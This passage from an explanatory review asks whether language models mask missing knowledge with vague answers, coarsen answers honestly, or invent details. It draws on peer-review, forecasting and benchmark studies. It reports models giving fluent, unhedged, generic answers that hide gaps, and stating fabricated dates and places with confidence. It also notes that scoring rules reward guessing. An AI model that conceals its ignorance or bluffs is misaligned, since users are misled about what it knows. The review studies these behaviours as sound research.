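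*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) found a similar pattern in real forecasts. It tested six models on 3,000 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket, without search tools or background information. The paper breaks Claude Opus's Brier score into components for events settled by the end of 2024, which the model's training data could cover, and for events settled from 30 June 2025, most of which came too late. On the later events, resolution fell from 0.048 to 0.034, meaning the forecasts were worse at separating events that happened from those that didn't. But calibration error also fell, from 0.023 to 0.012, and the Brier score improved from 0.207 to 0.193. The score improved because the uncertainty component, which depends only on the questions' outcomes, fell by 0.018, more than the whole improvement. The confidence intervals for the two periods overlap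 for both resolution and calibration error, so those changes could be partly chance.

The models' errors also became more alike on the later events, with the average correlation between pairs of models rising from 0.42 to 0.62. Li and colleagues suggest that the models were all hedging towards the base rate, the overall frequency of "yes". If so, their forecasts became less informative as their knowledge ran out, but this would not be masking, because a forecast of 50% openly shows that the forecaster can't say which way the event will go.

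### A correct coarse answer may be a guess

Coarse answers are safer partly because they are easier to guess, which Yona and colleagues concede about their GRANOLA scores. If a question asks where someone with a Russian-sounding name was born, "Russia" is a sensible guess even for a model that has no information about the person, while the right city is much harder to guess.

A correct vague answer is weaker evidence of knowledge than a correct specific one, because it is easier to guess. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model knows where a person was born. If it knows, it always answers correctly. If it doesn't, it guesses from the person's name, and gets the country right 80% of the time and the city right 10% of the time. A correct country raises the probability that the model knew from 50% to only 56%, while a correct city raises it to 91%.

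Yona and colleagues check for trivial answers by blanking out the name in the question. This does not catch guesses that depend on the name. A stricter check would replace the person with an invented one whose name suggests the same background. Srinivas and colleagues created such names for a different purpose, including Australian-sounding substitutes for the cyclist Allan Peiper. If a model also answers "Australia" for an invented cyclist, the same answer for Peiper is poor evidence that it knows anything about him.

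The objection applies to both sides of the debate. Without a check for stereotyped guessing, a high score on coarse answers may overstate what a model knows, and a developer could mistake the guessing for careful use of partial knowledge.

### Three conditions for masking

Three conditions turn the definition of masking into something an observer can check:

- **Vagueness rises as knowledge falls.** The model is more specific on similar questions when it has the facts.
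- **The answer does not disclose the gap.** It contains no hedge or admission, and it does not fall so plainly short of the question that a reader would infer ignorance.
- **A request for specifics fails.** When asked for the missing detail, the model gives more vague text, a wrong detail, or different details on different occasions.

In a hypothetical example, a user asks a chatbot what an obscure engineer changed when she rebuilt a collapsed bridge. The chatbot replies that she "addressed the weaknesses of the original design and drew on the best engineering knowledge of her day". The reply is fluent and unhedged, but it would fit almost any engineer who rebuilt a bridge. When the user asks which part she changed, the chatbot says she concentrated on the elements most responsible for the collapse. In three new conversations, the user insists on a one-word answer and gets "piers", "deck"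 and "cables". Asked the same question about a famous bridge, the chatbot correctly names the part and the material.

All three conditions hold, so masking is the best explanation, but a slightly different exchange would have supported a different one. If the chatbot had correctly named the piers as soon as the user asked, it would have had the knowledge all along, and its first reply would look like a habit of style. An equally empty answer about the famous bridge would also suggest a habit, since the chatbot could supply those details on request. If it had said that the engineer led the rebuilding but that it did not know what she changed, it would have disclosed the gap. One comparison with a famous bridge is still weak evidence, and a proper test would need many questions, with the model's knowledge of each measured separately.

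Disclosure is the hardest condition to judge. Even without a hedge, "England" may reveal a gap in the model's knowledge to a reader who asked for a town, as "Somewhere in the South of France" did to Grice's traveller, but not to a reader who only wanted a country. A model that discloses nothing may still be able to detect the problem. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models could often recognise an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, but otherwise did not mention the ambiguity. Ambiguity is not missing knowledge, but a model could similarly fail to mention a gap in its knowledge that it can detect.

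### Generic answers in expert work

Expert work is a natural place to look for vague answers that hide missing knowledge, because a generic professional opinion can pass for a competent one. In the most useful study so far, *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues had three models from 2025 review 50 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and 31 papers later published in the journal *Nature Communications*. The models reviewed the same versions that the human reviewers had seen, and the researchers measured specificity with Granuscore. For the ICLR papers, they could also compare the models' ratings with the human reviewers' ratings and the conference's decisions.

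| Reviewer (ICLR papers) | Granuscore (higher is more general) | Correlation with human ratings | Average rating of accepted papers minus rejected papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60.7 | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3 | 70.0 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Llama 4 | 70.1 | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Human reviewers | 68.4 | n/a | 1.53 |

Among the models, GPT-5 wrote the most specific reviews and was also the most competent. It was the only one whose ratings followed the quality of the papers, and it raised 46% of the concerns that Fichtl and colleagues classed as essential in the human reviews, compared with 26% for Qwen3 and 22% for Llama 4. It raised more of these concerns partly because its reviews were longer. Its ICLR reviews averaged 3,447 words and Llama 4's averaged 1,893, and differences in the overall share of human concerns covered became small when adjusted for length.

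Three models are too few to establish a link, and they differ in much besides knowledge. The human reviewers are a warning against reading too much into the pattern. Their reviews were nearly as general as those of Qwen3 and Llama 4, yet their ratings separated accepted from rejected papers best. (They had an advantage here, because the conference used their reviews in making its decisions.)

In the same study, Qwen3's ratings of ICLR papers hardly distinguished good papers from bad ones. GPT-5, acting as a judge, still gave Qwen3's reviews an average of 5.8 out of 7 and the human reviews 3.5, so a developer who relied on that judge would have missed the weakness.

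*Unveiling the Merits and Defects of LLMs in Automatic Review Generation* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) examined how human and model reviews vary with the quality of the paper. The study collected 6,495 human reviews of 1,683 conference papers, sorted the papers into good, borderline and weak, and had five models review them. A program then counted the scientific terms, such as methods, tasks and metrics, in each section of a review. For ICLR 2025, human reviewers used an average of 9.1 such terms when listing the weaknesses of good papers and 13.7 for weak papers. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, used 3.7 and 3.9. But when it listed the strengths of good papers, it used about 16% more terms than the human reviewers did.

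GPT-4o thus gave specific details when it could draw on the paper's own account of its merits, but few when it had to find faults itself. A lack of the expertise needed to criticise the papers would explain this, but so would a habit of praise, and the models in this study did tend to overrate borderline and weak papers.

Levina (2026) reports that leading models also give uniform business advice. Across thousands of simulations, they almost always chose the same fashionable strategies, whatever the company's circumstances. Fortune (2026) quotes the researchers' warning that such advice can still "sound highly tailored". A manager who saw only one answer would be unlikely to notice that other companies were getting the same one. But the uniformity could come from a bias towards fashionable ideas as easily as from ignorance of strategy.

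None of these studies tests whether missing knowledge causes the generic output. A direct test would use one model and measure how well it understands each paper or business problem, for example with factual questions with known answers. It would then check whether the model gives more general advice on the papers or problems it understands less well, and whether it can supply the specifics when asked.

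## The case that a coarser answer is the right use of partial knowledge

Supporters of the second view agree that a speaker who knows less will often be less specific, but they don't consider this a fault. Someone who knows that Mark Bils was born in 1958, but not on which day, could name a day, which would almost certainly be wrong, or say "I don't know", which would withhold the year. If they say "1958", they share everything they know about the date and claim nothing more. On this view, "1958" is the honest answer, and a model in the same position should give it too.

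Psychologists studied this choice in people long before anyone studied it in language models. They call the level of detail in an answer its *grain size*.

### How people choose the level of detail

Yaniv and Foster's *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (1995) describes a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. Their *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (1997) recounts one of their earlier studies, in which people compared two estimates of the number of United Nations member countries in 1987, "140–150" and "50–300", and learned that the correct number was 159. Only the second range contains 159, but 90% of them preferred the first.

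In Yaniv and Foster's model, listeners judge an error against the precision that the speaker claimed:

normalized error = |*t* − *m*| / *g*

Here *t* is the true value, *m* the midpoint of the range and *g* its width. The normalized error is 1.4 for "140–150" and 0.06 for "50–300", so the narrow range was less accurate by this measure, and listeners preferred it because it was far more informative. It was also a near miss, with a midpoint 14 away from the true value, compared with 16 for the wide range. The study shows that listeners can reject an answer for being too vague even when they know it is true. It doesn't show that people would rather have a wrong name than a correct general description, because many facts, such as who founded a company, don't allow near misses.

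Speakers seem to anticipate this. In the 1997 paper, 44 students at the University of Chicago answered 42 general-knowledge questions as if a friend had asked them in conversation. For each question they chose among up to six scales, which for a historical date ran from the whole period down to a single year. If they had always given their best guess on the finest scale, 5% of their answers would have been right, compared with 67% on the second-widest scale. Instead, they used wider scales when they were less sure, and between 37% and 56% of their answers were right on every scale except the widest, where no answer could be wrong.

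A witness who swears to tell the whole truth and nothing but the truth faces the same trade-off. Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer (2002), in *Strategic Regulation of Grain Size in Memory Reporting*, studied this trade-off with 40 students at the University of Haifa. Each student answered 40 questions about quantities and dates twice, once narrowly and once broadly. For example, they gave a two-year range and a ten-year range for the fall of the Berlin Wall. The students then imagined they were expert witnesses before a government committee and chose which of their two answers to give to each question. The table shows how often the narrow and broad answers were right, grouped by which one the students chose.

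| Answer the student chose | Share of choices | Narrow answer right | Broad answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 41% | 50% | 88% |
| Broad | 59% | 21% | 67% |

The students gave up detail mostly where it was doubtful. When they chose the broad answer, the narrow one would have been right only 21% of the time. If they had cared only about being right, they would always have chosen the broad answer.

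A second experiment suggests how they managed this. Its 32 students also estimated the chance that each answer was right. They were overconfident, especially about narrow answers, which they gave an average 45% chance of being right when only 28% were. Still, given one right and one wrong answer from the same student, the right one would have the higher estimate about 75% of the time.

Goldsmith and colleagues describe a simple rule that would produce such choices. A witness asked about the time of an accident first considers an answer to the nearest minute, then to the nearest five minutes, then ten, and gives the first answer they are, say, 90% sure of. The methods for language models described below follow much the same rule.

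The rule works less well when people know very little, because the only answer they can be sure of may be useless. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) therefore added a second requirement, a minimum level of informativeness. When participants could not meet both requirements, they often gave a more precise answer than their confidence justified, although they were free to choose any grain size. Where the experiment allowed it, they could avoid this conflict by answering "don't know". The case for coarse answers therefore no longer applies when the only safe answer is too general to be useful, and an honest speaker should then admit to not knowing.

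### Combining several answers into one

Yona and colleagues take the same behaviour in people as their model. Asked when someone was born, a parent gives the full date, a fan of a celebrity may give only the year or decade, and a stranger says they don't know. Their method for getting a language model to do likewise is *decoding with response aggregation*, or DRAG. ("Decoding" means turning a model's probabilities into text.) It needs no further training and has two stages:

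1. **Sampling.** The model answers the same question several times, with enough randomness for the answers to differ.
2. **Aggregation.** A language model receives the question and all the answers. Its instructions are to write the most specific answer that is consistent with every one of them, or "IDK" (I don't know) if they have nothing meaningful in common.

ChatGPT's three dates for Mark Bils agree only on the year, so the final answer is "1958". For Leslie Ash, the final answer combines the three sampled birthplaces into "England".

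When sampled answers conflict, the aggregation stage gives a coarser answer, even if one of them is more common than the rest. One example in the instructions lists the birthplaces Hamburg, Hamburg, Bonn and Berlin. The correct result is given as "Germany" rather than Hamburg, because Hamburg is inconsistent with the other two cities. A single stray answer is therefore enough to make the result coarser. Drawing more samples or adding more randomness also tends to make it coarser, so a developer can use these settings to trade detail for safety.

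DRAG treats agreement between answers as a sign of knowledge, but a model can also repeat a mistake. If all three dates had fallen in 1956, the final answer would have been "1956", and the procedure would not have caught the error.

### What the GRANOLA study found

Yona and colleagues tested DRAG on GRANOLA-EQ, a set of 12,452 questions with answers at several levels of detail. The questions cover 16 kinds of fact, such as where someone was born or who founded a company. The medium and large versions of PaLM 2, which Google released in 2023 and has since replaced, answered them without access to outside sources.

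Yona and colleagues compared strict accuracy, which counts only the most specific answer as right, with their multi-level accuracy. With ordinary decoding, the two differed by only about 5 points. The large model, for instance, gave the most specific answer to 49.5% of the questions, answered 5.6% correctly but more coarsely, and got the other 44.9% wrong. With DRAG, the gap grew to nearly 20 points.

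For the medium model, those points came from giving true but less specific answers to many questions that it would otherwise have got wrong or declined. With ordinary decoding, it was wrong on 50% of the questions. When the prompt allowed it to answer "IDK", it was wrong on 37%, declined 20%, and gave correct coarse answers to about 5%. With DRAG, it was wrong on 35%, declined 7%, and gave correct coarse answers to 20%.

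DRAG also lowered the share of questions with a fully specific correct answer from 43% to 38%, so it made some fully correct answers coarser. More than a third of its answers were still wrong at every level.

Yona and colleagues then sorted the questions by how many views the subject's Wikipedia page received. As the subjects became more obscure, strict accuracy under DRAG fell steeply, but multi-level accuracy levelled off. Yona and colleagues conclude that the models knew something about even very rare subjects, but in less detail. Some of that apparent knowledge may be guessing. With ordinary decoding, multi-level accuracy did not level off, so a standard test would have made the models appear to know almost as little about the broad facts as about the details.

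In 2026, Ellinger and colleagues found that more recent models also often gave the level of detail the question implied, whatever their confidence, on tests that require very specific answers. But when Ellinger and Groh trained several models on examples built from what each model could already produce consistently or recognise, all of them learned to adjust their level of detail to their confidence, including on kinds of question that were not in the training data.

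### Selective abstraction in longer texts

A biography can't be made safer as a whole in the way a single date can, because it mixes claims that the model is sure of with claims that it is not. In February 2026, Goren and colleagues proposed *selective abstraction*, which adjusts each claim separately. The same model does all the writing and scoring:

1. It writes an ordinary answer.
2. It splits the answer into separate claims. The biographies in the study contained about 50 each.
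3. It rates its confidence in each claim from 0 to 100.
4. For each claim that falls below a chosen threshold, it writes a ladder of more and more general versions and rates those too. The last rung is to drop the claim.
5. The method keeps the most specific version that scores above the threshold.
6. The model writes a new text from the claims that remain.

Suppose a model has a confidence of 55 that Amelia Earhart was born on July 24, 1897, 70 that she was born in July 1897, 88 that she was born in 1897, and 97 that she was born in the 1890s (these numbers are invented). The new text would give the year at a threshold of 85, but only the decade at a threshold of 95.

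Goren and colleagues checked 582 steps in the ladders by hand, and in 96% of them the new version was, as intended, less specific than the previous one and followed from it. Language-model judges found that 96% of the selected claims survived the final rewriting in full.

The main experiments used five models: GPT-5.2, two open-weight models from OpenAI (gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b) and two Qwen3 models. The prompts came from two benchmarks. FactScore supplied 183 requests for biographies, and LongFact supplied 76 questions on subjects such as astronomy and biology. Goren and colleagues compared selective abstraction with seven alternatives:

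- deleting every claim below the threshold
- asking the model to revise its whole answer
- repeating that revision several times
- asking the model to revise the doubtful claims one at a time, without a ladder
- asking for a suitable level of detail from the start
- DRAG, adapted to long texts
- chain-of-verification, in which the model checks its own draft

Raising the threshold lowers the risk (the share of unsupported claims) but also the coverage (the share of information kept). Plotting risk against coverage for every threshold gives a curve, and a smaller area under it means fewer errors for the same amount of information. Compared with deleting claims, selective abstraction reduced this area for every model on both benchmarks, by an average of 20.68% for biographies and 13.24% for LongFact. The largest reduction was 35.61%, for GPT-5.2's biographies, from 11.64 to 7.49 (100 would mean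 that every claim was unsupported). These percentages are relative changes in the area, not in the number of errors.

Selective abstraction beat its closest competitor, revising doubtful claims one at a time, by an average of only 7% to 8%, and did very slightly worse on one model's biographies. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from letting a model weaken individual claims instead of deleting them, and the ladder adds a smaller improvement. DRAG, which was designed for short answers, did much worse on long ones. At the same coverage, its risk was 16 points higher on biographies and 26 points higher on LongFact.

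The texts could still contain many errors. In a smaller trial on ten biographies by gpt-oss-120b, a threshold of 80 reduced the share of unsupported claims from 81% to 64% while keeping 76% of the information. The method can only soften claims to which the model assigns low confidence, and that confidence is an imperfect guide to whether a claim is correct. On the full set of biographies, this model gave a correct claim higher confidence than an incorrect one 74% of the time. That is close to the 75% for the students in Haifa, though the tasks are too different to compare strictly.

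gpt-oss-20b was confident but wrong when it wrote a biography of the film director George Cukor. Its first draft said that he was born on August 4, 1899 and died on August 11, 1993. Both dates are wrong. Cukor died in 1983. At a threshold of 75, the birth date became "in the 1890s", which is true, but the false date of death stayed. A threshold of 98 removed the false date but also 82% of the information, and the text ended with the sentence "At the end of his life, Cukor was an older adult."

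Goren and colleagues also tested whether the coarser texts were more useful. Three runs of a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, compared 100 pairs of original and rewritten answers blind, with access to web search for checking facts. The majority preferred the rewritten answer in 58 pairs and the original in 21, and the rest were ties. A person who judged 30 of the pairs agreed with the majority on 25. But the results depended heavily on which model wrote the answers. For gpt-oss-120b, the judges preferred the rewritten answer 18 times and never preferred the original. For GPT-5.2, they preferred the rewritten answer 3 times and the original 12 times, often because the two were about equally accurate and the original contained more information.

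The samples are small, at 20 pairs per model, but the pattern makes sense. Coarsening helps most when the details are often wrong. If most are right, it removes more correct details than wrong ones, unless the model can identify the wrong ones. The right level of detail therefore depends on the model as well as the question, and a threshold that suits a weak model may make a strong one needlessly vague.

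### The reply to the charge of concealment

Critics can object that these methods help hide gaps in a model's knowledge. Readers of the final biography of Cukor can't tell that the model first wrote a full date of birth and then assigned it low confidence.

Defenders of coarse answers reply that withholding true partial knowledge also misleads people. Ellinger and Groh point out that abstention discards whatever the model does know, and Yona and colleagues call declining to answer potentially "overly aggressive" for the same reason. Under Grice's maxims, a cooperative speaker who knew the year of Bils's birth would mention it, so someone who hears "I don't know" may reasonably but falsely conclude that the speaker doesn't know even the decade. Someone who hears "1958" may also be wrong about what the speaker knows, by assuming the speaker could have given the full date, but still learns the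 year.

Suppose a reader wants to know whether Bils was old enough to vote in US presidential elections, for which the minimum age is 18. The answer "1958" is enough to tell the reader that Bils was old enough in 1980, while "I don't know" is not. The year correctly leaves the question open for the election of November 2, 1976, because someone born in 1958 could have been 17 or 18 that day. Bils was born on December 1, 1958, and turned 18 four weeks too late to vote in it. Any of the three dates that ChatGPT invented would have led the reader to the wrong conclusion about 1976.

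This is a good defence of "1958", which is coarse but not vague, but a much weaker one of "an older adult", which is true of almost anyone who has had a long life. A model that writes "an older adult" because it doesn't know when Cukor died, and doesn't say so, is masking in the sense defined earlier, even if every step of the procedure was reasonable. The defence also assumes that the model knows the coarse claim. If it guessed the country from a person's name, it had no partial knowledge to preserve.

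Selective abstraction can also go too far when it is applied to advice. Goren and colleagues tested it on a question about a friend who had stopped replying after a small argument. The original answer suggested that the friend might be upset, unsure how to respond, overwhelmed or busy. At a threshold of 90, this became "Your friend might be experiencing something or be in a particular state". The original answer had only offered possibilities, so there was no false claim to avoid, and generalizing them removed the only useful part. Coarsening makes sense when a model partly knows a fact, but nobody expected the model to know what the friend was feeling.

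### Whether an unmarked coarse answer discloses enough

A coarse answer discloses the gap by itself only if readers draw the same kind of inference as Grice's traveller.

There is some evidence that people pay attention to grain size. Zhang and Schwarz (2012), in *How and Why 1 Year Differs from 365 Days*, found that consumers consider estimates in finer units more precise and have more confidence in them, even when the quantity is the same, as with "1 year", "12 months" and "365 days". A reader might therefore take "1958" as a sign that the model knows less than if it had given a full date. But the same tendency makes an invented "May 19, 1958" more convincing than a "1958" that reflects what the model knows.

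A coarse answer also doesn't show why it is coarse. Someone questioning a witness can find out by asking. Goldsmith and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional interview in which a witness first puts the time at "Around 5 o'clock, maybe 5:30" and then, when asked to be more specific, narrows it to between 5:15 and 5:30. The witness could have been more precise at first, but only the follow-up question showed this. A chatbot's user can ask too, but only if they suspect that something is missing.

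This is less likely in a long text. Someone who requests a biography of Cukor has not asked for his date of birth, so "in the 1890s" doesn't look like an incomplete answer. Readers also can't see which claims the method has dropped. The instructions for the final stage of selective abstraction tell the model to use only the remaining claims and to omit any that carry little information, but they don't tell it to mention what has changed. Goren and colleagues themselves recommend that systems in high-stakes settings tell users when abstraction has been applied.

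A model could disclose the gap in a short answer with a few extra words: "He was born in 1958. I know only the year." The reader then knows that the model left out the day and month for lack of knowledge and not as a choice of style, so the answer no longer counts as masking. The reader can look elsewhere for the full date, and has a reason to distrust any date the model produces if pressed.

The extra sentence is also a new claim, and it can be false. A model that adds "I know only the year" is claiming to know the year. If the year was a guess, or a mistake the model makes every time, the sentence makes the answer seem more reliable than it is. The model could disclose the same gap without making that claim by saying "I'm not sure of the exact date."

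In a biography with 50 claims, a note after each softened one would make the text tedious to read. A single note at the end could say that the model left out or generalized some dates, film titles and awards because its confidence in them was low. Selective abstraction already produces a list of the original claims and their replacements, so a program could fairly easily write the note from that list, without prompting the model to assess its confidence again. Neither Yona and colleagues nor Goren and colleagues tested whether such notes help readers.

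## The case that models invent details when they lack knowledge

Supporters of the third view expect a model that lacks a fact to give a precise answer it has no grounds for, as one did when it answered "Edmonton" to a question about Leslie Ash's birthplace. The charge of concealment assumes instead that the model would become vaguer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* opens with a case similar to the Ash example. In May 2025, researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open-weight model, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the paper's authors, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different date on each of three attempts, and none was in autumn, when Kalai's birthday falls.

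If models usually invent details they don't know, vague answers should rarely hide missing knowledge, because a model that doesn't know a date would usually make one up instead of answering vaguely.

### Specific completions for unfamiliar names

Srinivas and colleagues tested whether models have what they would need for a Gricean retreat. A model would need internal signs of whether a name is unfamiliar and how specific its next words will be, and it would have to connect the two.

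The test uses about 4,500 examples of eight kinds of fact from Wikidata: where a person was born or died, where a company was founded or has its headquarters, which network first aired a programme, who owns a product, what genre a musician plays and what position an athlete plays. Each example is an unfinished sentence, such as "Allan Peiper was born in". Some versions add a sentence or two of context that leaves out clues such as "Australian". The test also uses the invented names described earlier. An invented cyclist has no birthplace, so any town a model names for him is made up.

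Srinivas and colleagues ran the test on Pythia, a family of models with between 70 million and 12 billion parameters. These models were trained only on The Pile, a public collection of text, so the researchers could search it for the names. For each kind of fact, they checked 500 real names and 500 invented ones. Depending on the kind of fact, the median real name appeared between 112 and 1,989 times in the training text, and the median invented name between 0 and 2 times.

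To look for the two internal signs, they trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that take a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) as input. One probe read the activations at the end of the name and predicted whether the name was real. Its accuracy was measured by AUROC, the chance that it scores a random real name higher than a random invented one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUROC was above 0.9 for models with more than 2 billion parameters. The signal was strongest just before the middle layers, and even the smallest models showed a weaker signal.

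The other probe used the activations just before the completion to predict whether it would be specific or general. It did no better than chance in the early layers but much better in later ones.

The models' completions did not reflect these signals. Srinivas and colleagues had the versions with 1.4 billion and 12 billion parameters complete the sentences freely, and the completions were overwhelmingly specific for real and invented names alike. One possible explanation is that a model happens to begin with a specific word and then has to continue from it. To test this, the researchers wrote correct general completions, such as "his hometown" or "a region in his country", and compared the probabilities the models assigned to these and to wrong specific completions. The larger models still assigned higher probabilities to the specific ones, and more context strengthened this preference.

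The smallest models favoured the general completions. Srinivas and colleagues suggest that small models store rare names poorly and fall back on common words, while larger models have learned that encyclopedias and news reports are usually specific. This is the study's only hint that a lack of knowledge can make a model vaguer.

The first probe detects only whether a name is familiar, and a model could have seen Peiper's name hundreds of times without learning where he was born. The general completions were also mostly vague rather than coarse. "Allan Peiper was born in his hometown" is true, but hardly anyone would write it, so a preference for the name of a town may reflect how people usually write as much as overconfidence. A fairer general completion would be "Australia".

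More importantly, the Pythia models are *base models*, which have learned to continue text but have had no preference training, or any other training to answer questions, admit ignorance or please a reader. The study therefore can't show how assistants such as ChatGPT behave, but it does suggest that large base models don't generally become vague when they lack a fact. If an assistant built on one does use vague answers to hide missing knowledge, it probably learned to do so in later training.

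### Why base models guess

A base model learns to match the probabilities of its training text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives a mathematical argument that this leads to errors even if every sentence in that text is true.

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it has never seen. It can still learn that a sentence about a birthday usually contains a date. When the sentence is about an unfamiliar person, the model spreads its probability over many dates, and only one of the 365 possible dates is right.

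The number of such errors depends on how many facts the training text leaves out. The paper estimates this from the facts that appear exactly once, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If many birthdays appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all. For a base model that is roughly calibrated, the argument gives

error rate ≳ share of facts in the training text that appear exactly once

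where ≳ means "at least, apart from small corrections". If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It should rarely get a country's capital wrong, because capitals appear again and again.

The formula concerns truth rather than specificity, but it fits what Srinivas and colleagues observed. People who write about a birthday usually give the day and month, so a model that imitates them will do the same whether or not it has seen the date.

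Even so, a finished assistant need not invent details. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* points out that a model can avoid these errors by declining to answer when it is uncertain, and that developers could train it to do so. The paper argues that the errors persist because most tests reward guessing.

### When a guess pays

If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, even a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know". Nine of the ten widely used tests the paper examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

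To remove this incentive, its authors propose a penalty for errors, which the test states in its instructions. The test chooses a confidence level *t* and deducts *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If *p* is the chance that an answer is right, its average score is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

"I don't know" scores zero, so answering pays only if this expression is positive. Multiplying by (1 − *t*) gives the condition *p*(1 − *t*) > *t*(1 − *p*). The term −*pt* appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

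*p* > *t*

A model should therefore answer only if its confidence is above the threshold *t*. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. At a threshold of zero there is no penalty, so any guess with a chance of being right is worth making.

The same reasoning extends to coarser answers. It is easiest to follow on a shifted scale, on which a wrong answer earns 0, "I don't know" earns *t* and a right specific answer earns 1. The differences between the scores keep the same proportions, so the best choice stays the same. Suppose a right coarse answer earns a share *v* of the credit for a specific one. On the shifted scale it earns

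*k* = *t* + *v*(1 − *t*)

If the coarse answer has a chance *q* of being right, the average score is *p* for the specific answer, *kq* for the coarse answer and *t* for "I don't know", and the best reply is the one with the highest average.

The table applies this to the earlier example, in which "Clapham" had a 30% chance of being right, "London" 60% and "England" 90%. When the test gives partial credit, "London" earns 0.6 points and "England" 0.3.

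| Scoring rule | "Clapham" | "London" | "England" | "I don't know" | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *t* = 0, no partial credit | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | "Clapham" |
| *t* = 0, partial credit | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0 | "London" |
| *t* = 0.5, no partial credit | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.50 | "I don't know" |
| *t* = 0.5, partial credit | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.50 | "England" |
| *t* = 0.75, partial credit | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.75 | "I don't know" |

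Right-or-wrong grading thus discourages coarse answers as well as abstentions. A penalty for errors does not fix this on its own. If *v* is zero, a coarse answer scores *tq*, which is never more than the *t* for "I don't know". A model graded this way learns to switch from a specific guess straight to abstention, even when it knows the country. The paper's example of a bluff is answering "September 30" where "Sometime in autumn" would be honest, but its proposed scoring gives no separate credit for the autumn answer.

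### Do developers face this incentive?

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested how scoring affects whether a simple remedy for hallucination looks worthwhile. They gave the SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Under the remedy, each model answered a question twice and abstained if it judged that its two answers disagreed.

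The remedy reduced errors but lowered accuracy for all four models, by 3 to 13 percentage points, because some of the discarded answers were right. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. But with a penalty of one point per error, the remedy raised every model's score, with GPT-5's, for example, rising from 0.05 to 0.28.

When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the models abstained more as the penalty for errors rose, so they had some ability to abstain that they did not use on ordinary questions. But they still guessed too often. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the remedy, so they would have done better by never answering.

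These experiments show that accuracy scores make a useful remedy look harmful, but not that such scores caused the models to guess. The concealment argument has the same weakness.

Some leaderboards have also started to penalize guessing. The main index from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, gives a 10% weight to accuracy on a test of factual knowledge and 5% to avoiding wrong answers on the same test, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

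### How often current models guess

That test is AA-Omniscience, a set of 3,000 questions in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines a model's "hallucination rate" as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right, not among all its answers.

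The rate varies widely among current models. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum reasoning effort. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

A low hallucination rate doesn't require more knowledge. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, which subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score is 54 and Claude Opus 5.5's is 48. Together with the hallucination rates, these imply that Carbon answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly, while Opus answered about 65% correctly and 17% wrongly. Carbon scored higher, despite fewer correct answers, because it guessed less. Claude Fable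 5.1 had the most correct answers of the three, at 68%, but its net score of 46 implies that it was wrong on about 22% of the questions, or roughly two thirds of those it didn't answer correctly.

Rates can also change quickly between versions. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis removed easy questions from the test in October, so the 51% isn't directly comparable with the later model's 59%.

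These figures support the third view for some models and count against it for others. When GPT-6.2 Astra does not answer a question correctly, it gives a wrong answer more than half the time. Gemini 4 Argon almost never does, so a language model does not have to invent an answer when it lacks a fact.

The rate is less informative about vagueness. It groups partial answers with abstentions, so a low figure could come from admitting ignorance or from incomplete replies. A wrong answer could also be coarse, like "Scotland" for Leslie Ash. Some wrong answers may be firmly learned mistakes that the model would repeat every time, while others are fresh guesses. Telling them apart would require asking each question several times.

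### Whether the wording reveals a guess

A guess does less harm if the model presents it as one. *Wrong with Confidence* examined whether models do this, using five open-weight models and 142 factual questions. Each question had a complete version and a version missing a crucial reference. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

The second question doesn't identify the chief, so the sensible reply is to ask which one is meant. The models asked or declined to answer in 33.7% of such cases. In the rest, they in effect supplied the missing name, and they stated their assumption or mentioned that something was missing in only 5.7% of those answers. The share of wrong answers among attempted questions rose from 39.1% for the complete versions to 52.0% for the incomplete ones.

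Most wrong answers (75.3%) had no hedge. The models hedged more often when they were wrong (24.7%) than when they were right (11.1%), but the difference was too small to be of much use. Ranking answers by how cautious they sounded would pick out the wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.56, barely above chance. Wrong answers to the incomplete questions were hedged 27.3% of the time, compared with 22.3% for the complete ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

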